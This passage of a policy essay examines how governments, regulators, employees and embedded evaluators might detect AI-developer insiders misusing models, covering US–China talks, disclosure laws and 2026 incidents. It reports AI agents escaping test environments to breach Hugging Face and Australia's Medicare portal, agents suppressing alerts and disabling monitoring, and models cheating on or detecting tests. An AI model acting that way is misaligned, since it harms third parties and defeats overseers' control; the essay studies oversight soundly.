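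### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have the most capable intelligence services among the AI powers, so an arrangement between them would matter more than almost any coalition of weaker states. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to produce a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes him. Preventing others from getting the models would not restrain executives at an AI developer, who are also non-state actors but already have them.

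Chinese officials say that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two governments announced what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

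Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the governments were still establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Eight days later, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Veja reported that the channel's details had not been settled.

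Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The same week as the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

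An agreement that humans must approve major operations would help somewhat against a coup, because it would give soldiers and officials a chance to refuse, but it would not help if the person approving them was one of the insiders.

The warning channel may be more useful, but it depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on cases of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Insiders quietly preparing to seize power might cause no such harm until the end.

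### When a state has not noticed its own insiders

Sabotage deterrence assumes that the leading state can decide to stop. Delaney treats the United States as a single actor for simplicity, but acknowledges that private companies make many key decisions about AI. He expects the government to become more involved if China attacks. But if a few executives are misusing a model without the government's knowledge, Washington cannot respond to Beijing's threats, however severe, by calling off the misuse.

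The executives may be harder to deter than a government. China could threaten to disable their data centres, but the executives might expect to succeed before China noticed, and they do not have to answer to a population that would suffer in a war. An attack could even help them. Their own government would probably want to protect the developer and restore its systems quickly, and the executives could use the emergency to demand more secrecy and fewer outside checks.

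The timing is also wrong, because Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to disable a dangerous project before it nears completion, whereas insiders may be using a model that is already finished. The inspections have the same limitation, since an AI inspector that reports only whether a site is building a destabilising new model would pass a developer whose chief executive was using last year's model to plan a coup.

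A foreign intelligence service that discovered the insiders could do more good by telling the American government than by attacking the developer. American officials would have reason to be suspicious, since China would gain from any disruption to a leading American firm. But American investigators could check the evidence themselves, and an inspection would take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if half of such warnings were false.

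A foreign intelligence service that learned of the plot might keep quiet. A warning could expose its spies inside the company, and it might prefer to blackmail the insiders or steal their model. If it chose to give a warning, it would need to find an American official who was not working with the insiders.

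## How soon outsiders learn what a developer has

Anyone who might stop the insiders, from a foreign spy service to the company that rents them computers, first has to learn what is happening. Outsiders might detect how much computing power a developer has, what its unreleased models can do, how people inside the firm use them, and what those people intend. Computing power is fairly easy to learn about, while intentions usually come out only when somebody talks.

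| What there is to detect | What reveals it | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data centres | Building sites, electricity supply, chip orders | Suppliers and local officials, then almost anyone who looks |
| What an unreleased model can do | Tests, everyday use, leaks, accidents | Staff, then testers and customers whom the developer chooses |
| How insiders use it | Access logs, records of requests, colleagues | Security staff and anyone the firm allows to read the logs |
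| What the insiders intend | Private conversations, documents, later conduct | People they trust, and sometimes investigators with a subpoena |

Outsiders can easily spot a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or running a secret model. It would help more to know how the developer divides its computing power. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers report what share of the computing power they use to run models in-house goes to models that do their research and engineering. A sharp rise in that share could mean that AI was taking over the laboratory's work. Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing the figure could push rivals to automate faster too. That would be a form of balancing, but it would also give insiders at several firms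 stronger systems.

A developer's staff learn what a new model can do by using it, while outsiders have to test it, if the developer lets them. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Many testers also share one connection with a usage limit, and models increasingly cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested. Even a thorough test may not reveal much about how a model behaves in other settings, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

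A few government officials can learn about a model before the public does, but only if its developer decides to show it to them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which American and British government institutes test models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to government organisations, among others, before finishing its own risk assessment.

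Use is much harder to observe than capability. When a firm releases a model, its users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals. Outsiders therefore know only what the firm tells them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose which tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. The last item is the most relevant to the worry about insiders. If a developer reported that 2,000 people could use its best model in March and six could in June, a regulator would know to ask why access had been cut.

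No test or log can establish intent by itself. An executive who asks a model to find weaknesses in military software may want to repair them, sell the repairs to the government or exploit them. Outsiders can only infer the purpose from what the executive does next or from what colleagues have heard, so in practice a warning about intent has to begin with evidence of use or with someone willing to report what they know.

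### How long models stay inside

Developers normally use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives two older examples from OpenAI, which finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months.

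Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Documents about the model had already leaked on 26 March through a misconfigured website system, according to the company blog Build Fast with AI (2026), so the public may have learned of it 30 days after staff got access. The public model Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June, 105 days after staff first had Mythos Preview.

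A lot can happen inside a firm in six weeks. Anthropic reported in a risk assessment that its staff used the model heavily for coding and for producing data, and Charnock and colleagues cite the company's finding that the model made staff about four times as productive on average. Six weeks is short compared with the eighteen-month window in the earlier example, but if progress were ten times faster, that window would shrink to just under eight weeks, and six weeks would use up more than three quarters of it.

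Redwood Research thinks that delays before release like those of GPT-4 and o1 have mostly disappeared, because competition pushes companies to release a model soon after they finish training and testing it. It doubts that staff now learn about capabilities much earlier than outsiders. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts the opposite, at least eventually, because a company whose AI system greatly speeds up its research has a strong reason to keep the system to itself and may never release it.

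Both could be right, because they concern different models. Competition shortens the usual gap, but the models a developer holds back longest are likely to be the ones it considers most dangerous or most valuable. The hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview would also make such a model useful to someone planning to seize power. The average gap can therefore be short even if the gap is long for the models that would most help such a person.

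Holding back a dangerous model also has drawbacks. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand the technology in time to react, and leaves fewer people with access to the best AI.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI systems escaped from their developers' tests and broke into other people's computers. The table gives the delays, counted from the start of each incident.

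| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent gets into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September, when the Australian government received a report | 84 days |
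| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack; 21 July, when OpenAI said its models were responsible | 5 days for the attack, 10 for the culprit |

Anadolu Agency (2026) reported the dates for Anthropic in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, and SBS News (2026) reported the dates for Medicare in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*.

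In all of these incidents, AI agents acted without authorisation, so the dates measure how quickly companies discover and disclose accidents, not how long a group of people could conceal an attempt to gain power.

The Hugging Face attack shows how little a developer may know about its own systems. A victim noticed it first. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026). CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks before the breach, the company missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.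 If the count should start in May, noticing took about two months longer than the table suggests.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company already had safeguards that would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it used them on the products it sold and not in these tests. This fits a prediction in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would tend to discover safety problems in their internal systems only after something failed.

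*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model" similar in scale to OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack also showed governments and competitors what that model could do, because the targeted company kept good records and was willing to speak publicly.

Careful insiders might give nobody such an opportunity. If an executive uses a model to plan an influence campaign, no outside company finds strange entries in its logs. But a plot could also be exposed sooner than an accident, because every participant knows about it from the first day and could tell someone, whereas nobody knows about an accident when it begins. The accidents are best treated as evidence of how quickly trouble is detected and reported. Detection and reporting were slow even when no human conspirator was working to prevent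 them.

The table also omits most incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents are not confirmed attacks on outsiders, but they suggest that the few incidents with public dates are a poor sample, probably skewed towards those with a victim who could complain.

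Investigators depend heavily on the developer's records, so a regulator who demands the logs after an incident first has to ask whether they are complete. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What developers must report

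California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover some internal use of AI models, so they are more relevant to insiders than most product law. The table follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of the rules, but the thresholds and European deadlines come from the rules themselves.

| Rules | Who has to report | Deadline for serious incidents | What they require on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
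| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A confidential summary every quarter of the catastrophic risks it could cause |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers whose models they build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state | 72 hours, or 24 for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same quarterly summary, and registration of the developer every two years |
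| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Between 2 and 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | A general description of safety procedures, with a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European code binds only companies that sign it. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most models that a company uses internally in the EU, but nobody has yet tested this.

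The short deadlines protect less than they appear to, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not discovered. An 84-day delay like the one over Medicare would still meet a 15-day deadline if the developer discovered the intrusion on day 69. In that case, New York's 72-hour deadline would shorten the delay by at most 12 days. Faster detection would help far more than a shorter deadline, but the law can do less to speed up detection.

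Quarterly summaries are due even when there has been no accident, so they might reveal a change in how a developer uses its models before anything goes wrong. But if the change comes on 2 January, the regulator may not read about it until April. By then the model could be quite different, since a company can keep training an internal model and giving it new tools without issuing a new version. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, each developer also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures.

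Kwon and Casper find other weaknesses in the American state laws. Under both laws, developers are expected to review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the firm, but neither law defines "extensively". Regulators receive a summary without the test results behind it, and they have no independent way under either law to check it. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations, where they have live access to monitoring data.

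A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and model. But officials would have to know which company to ask and what to ask for. Opponents of insiders generally face much the same difficulty. They could compel the firm to reveal almost anything once they suspected it, but they have no reason to suspect a system used only inside the firm.

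The content of the reports may be a bigger problem than their timing. Anthropic's compliance rules define catastrophic risk as foreseeable large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage. Insiders might cause no such harm until very late, which is also a problem for the US–China warning channel. A developer could honestly describe its model's dangers in every quarterly report without having to say what its chief executive used the model for.

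### Employees who might speak

Employees are the most likely source of an early warning about how insiders use a model. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose dangers. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous channel inside the company and monthly updates on what the firm is doing about their concerns. An engineer on another team who saw a strange request might not be covered. Kwon and Casper say the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

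Even a protected employee has to recognise something is wrong, realise it matters legally and accept the risk to their career. An internal reporting channel also helps less if the accused can influence the investigation, a particular worry when they run the company.

Events at OpenAI in October 2026 probably made employees more aware of that career risk. The company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but employees who are unsure whether they could lose their jobs for talking to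 an evaluator have a good reason to say less either way.

Small changes in willingness to speak can matter a good deal. In the earlier example of a plot that needs 100 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of warning somebody in time, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance to 1 per cent, that falls to about 63 per cent. For a plot of five people, the same change lowers it from about 10 per cent to 5. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would therefore help most against plans that need many people.

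### Evaluators inside the firm

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these *embedded evaluators* would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. If they had that access, they could discover misuse long before a court or a foreign government could, and without waiting for an accident.

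OpenAI's programme has begun in a limited form. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations that study AI systems:

- Apollo Research will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
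- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to check how its models behave.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these terms as a first step but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which outsiders know least about. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

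Anthropic seems to be further behind. In September it named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it had not yet settled what evaluators could see or how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A consultant who finds something alarming might hesitate to report it if doing so could endanger a larger contract.

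For opponents who have to act on evaluators' findings, what evaluators may publish matters as much as what they see. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic has since said that it lets evaluators it already knows control their own conclusions but keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information.

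Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An outsider could then treat the refusal as weak evidence of a problem, or as stronger evidence if OpenAI normally confirmed such things.

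The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what outside investigators can achieve. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the weeks when the company had missed its warnings. Three researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They still published 91 pages of findings within about six weeks of the attack, faster than most of the responses in the historical cases.

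Outsiders can learn more when they have more time and freedom to investigate. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR staff member spent three weeks, with Anthropic's agreement, trying to defeat some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several weaknesses it hadn't known about. Anthropic could then fix them, which also makes it harder for insiders to misuse its models.

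However, all this work is about AI systems that misbehave, not people who misuse systems that work properly. Apollo will examine whether models tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, but a model that obediently helps an executive plan a coup has not subverted those controls. An evaluator reading the records might notice such a request by chance. To look for one deliberately, the evaluator would need to know who can use each model with reduced safeguards, check that list against the access logs, and take any concern to someone who does not report to the executives. None of the four assignments, as OpenAI describes them, includes that job.

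## How governments, employees and publics responded in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, AI developers could hardly hide how powerful they had become, although insiders can hide how they use a model. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a television interviewer put the company's value at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The first condition for balancing, that somebody notices, was clearly met. Events since 2025 partly test the other four conditions, at least for developers that grow openly.

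A government limits an AI developer's power if it leaves the firm with less money, computing power or business than it would otherwise have had. If the firm keeps all of these but has to behave better, the government has limited only its conduct, which would hardly hinder insiders unless the new rules happened to cover what they were doing.

| Response | Date | Trigger | Instrument | Result by early December 2026 | What it limited |
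|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | 17 November 2023 | Loss of trust in Sam Altman | Dismissal | Altman back within five days | Neither |
| US Defense Department | 27 February 2026 | Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses of its model | Ban on federal use, two "supply chain risk" designations | One designation struck down, one upheld | Power, slightly |
| AI employees | July 2026 | Speed of AI development | Open letter | No binding change | Neither |
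| European Union | 29 August 2026 | New powers, then AI incidents | Binding requests for information | Answers under review, further questions | Neither so far |
| Senate subcommittee | 9 September 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Letter with 16 questions | OpenAI pointed to its own published report | Neither so far |
| White House | 29 September 2026 | Concern about AI incidents | Voluntary accord with six companies | First deadline on 31 December | Conduct, if the firms comply |
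| Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed 30 September 2026 | AI incidents and possible harm to consumers | Demands for documents and testimony | No formal action by early November | Neither so far |
| Eight US states | 14 October 2026 | Alleged harm to minors | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Before the court | Conduct, if they win |
| American voters | 3 November 2026 | Many issues, including AI and data centres | Votes | Democratic control of Congress from January | Neither so far |

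### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The harshest action against a developer grew out of a contract dispute. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies in July 2025. The department later insisted on using Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

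Officials did not need allies or a new law to act against Anthropic. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Evidently a government can agree very quickly to act against a developer when it has a grievance of its own. But the grievance here was that Anthropic would not supply something, and nothing the department demanded would have reduced what Anthropic's executives could do with their own models.

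Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March, 27 days after the president's order, but gave the government a week to appeal, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. She blocked it permanently on 27 August. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, that designation required every military contractor to cut its commercial ties with Anthropic, and Lin found that officials had imposed it to retaliate for the company's public criticism.

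In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider.

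The first ruling is encouraging for cases where the insiders are officials, because a single judge took less than a month to suspend part of a punishment that the president had backed. The second ruling is less encouraging, because the department needed only one of its two laws to work.

The judges also disagreed about how much power a developer has over people who rely on its model. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority in Washington, thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send out updates. Lin had found that Anthropic had no back door into models on national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier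 than any other "black box" model. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Katsas's reasoning would apply much more strongly to a developer whose insiders had trained a hidden loyalty into a military system. If the ruling stands, the department has a tested legal power to remove such a developer once it discovers the loyalty. But officials could use the same power to remove a supplier whose model refuses illegal orders and keep one whose model obeys them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, welcomed the ruling because no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, since Anthropic is unelected, but the two uses it refused, surveillance and autonomous weapons,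 are among those an official planning a coup would most want.

The government still depended on Anthropic while punishing it. It used Claude in Iran and, as Lin noted, kept discussing how it might use Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. In June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them 18 days later.

By 20 November the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", Michael told the broadcaster CNBC, but Anthropic kept growing. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the government's actions, but also caution among contractors. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for the department's classified systems. Washington therefore took some business from Anthropic and gave more to other developers, leaving the industry as a whole about as powerful as before.

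### What the inquiries asked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, when Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) summarised the case.

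In 2024 the FTC examined how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, might affect competition. Its new investigation concerns risks to consumers instead (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The commission wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The investigation could force developers to change how they design their models, as Anthropic warned investors, but a developer could make all those changes and still be just as dominant.

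FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued in September that companies must answer for what their products do, saying that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If so, investigators should want to know who gave the instructions, including whether it was an insider. But none of the document categories in press reports covers which executives can use an unreleased model, or for what purposes.

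Congress has mostly sent letters. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI had already investigated and published a detailed report. Members of the House had earlier asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The article predicts that the letters will achieve little. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the prediction is reasonable, since Congress has passed few of the technology laws that members of both parties say they want.

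Threatening subpoenas worked better. New York's city council wanted the leading developers to testify about AI risks, and its speaker said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Representatives of those three companies and Meta answered questions under oath on 5 October. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena. The council got executives to testify within weeks, but it has no power to change how a developer uses a model in California.

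State governments have stronger tools because they can ask courts for orders that bind a company, with penalties if executives ignore them. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. After the Hugging Face attack, California sued separately to seek court-ordered changes. On present evidence, these suits would make OpenAI's products safer but would do little to reduce its power.

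### Europe's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Market restrictions could limit a developer's power, because a firm that loses European customers has less money for its next model.

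The European Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, when it sent binding requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models on the market, and a second set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe.

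Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that companies had reported AI incidents but the European Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission has inspection powers, but when it relies on the press to learn of incidents, it can respond only to those the press reports.

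The law may also not cover the models that matter most for insiders. Some lawyers argue that it excludes models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, insiders who kept an unreleased model under control might avoid attention.

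The largest developers could afford even a maximum fine. A firm with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the value investors put on Anthropic in November. Blocking a model would hurt the developer more, but it would also hurt European companies, which would lose a tool that American and Asian competitors could still use. No European measure would stop insiders from using the model at the developer's headquarters.

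### When a government sides with a developer

On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. An Associated Press headline described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. Each company promised four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists:

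- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for example to stop them from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors that reads the audits and makes the company fix what they find.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". But after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December and aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

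A board committee and an outside auditor could be among the first to discover that executives were misusing a model. But like the embedded evaluators, they are supposed to look for misbehavior by the model itself rather than misuse by people.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the administration has also taken stricter steps. In June it set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release, and a federal task force that Ferguson helps lead has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

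In 2026 the US government had several reasons to side with AI developers. It wanted AI for its armed forces and a lead over China, and technology companies gave money to projects the president cared about. The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records* reports that Nvidia and Apple each committed $25 million to the president's new White House ballroom, out of $333 million in private donations. Officials who have accepted such gifts may find it harder to act against the donors, though the gifts do not prove that any donor got a favour in return.

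Governments moved against developers mainly when one refused an official's demand, as Anthropic did, or when AI systems harmed or intruded on people who could complain. Almost nobody acted against a developer simply because it had become too strong. Levy and Thompson similarly found that states rarely combined against leading sea powers just because they were strong.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders is an exception. He announced in September that he would propose banning "superintelligent AI" and pausing advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill would limit the power of every leading American developer at once, but they would keep the models they already have, so it would restrain future insiders more than present ones.

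### Rules that the firms ask for

Some of the demand for regulation comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI's representative told New York's council that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough (ABC Color, *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026). Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out.

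He may be right about some proposals. If every developer had to spend $100 million a year on audits, a firm with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend half. The rule would widen the leader's advantage and reduce the number of rivals able to check it. But regulation can still bind a developer that asked for it. A rule's effect on insiders depends less on who proposed it than on whether it lets someone outside their control see who uses the best models.

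### Employees

OpenAI's staff once combined within days, but their aim was to reinstate their chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday. Only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him stayed on the new board.

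The board had noticed something it disliked, agreed on a remedy and carried it out. The remedy failed because the company could hardly function without the employees who were threatening to leave. Their letter worked much like a strike. It also solved the coordination problem that Singh found among officers in a coup, because each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. Many of them also had money at stake, because they would have been able to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

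This doesn't show that the staff would have backed a seizure of power. The directors gave them almost no evidence, and a board that showed employees proof of a plot might have got a very different response. But a board that removes a chief executive may have to convince hundreds of people over a weekend, which is harder if it keeps its evidence secret, as lawyers often recommend. A threat like the staff's would be weaker if AI could do their work, whether they made it to save a leader or to resist one.

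Employees have since used their influence in the other direction, with less success. In July 2026 AI workers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title that called for the industry to slow down, so the workers' concern had clearly reached at least one person who could act on it. But a letter alone takes nothing away from a developer. The 2023 letter was powerful because it threatened a mass departure.

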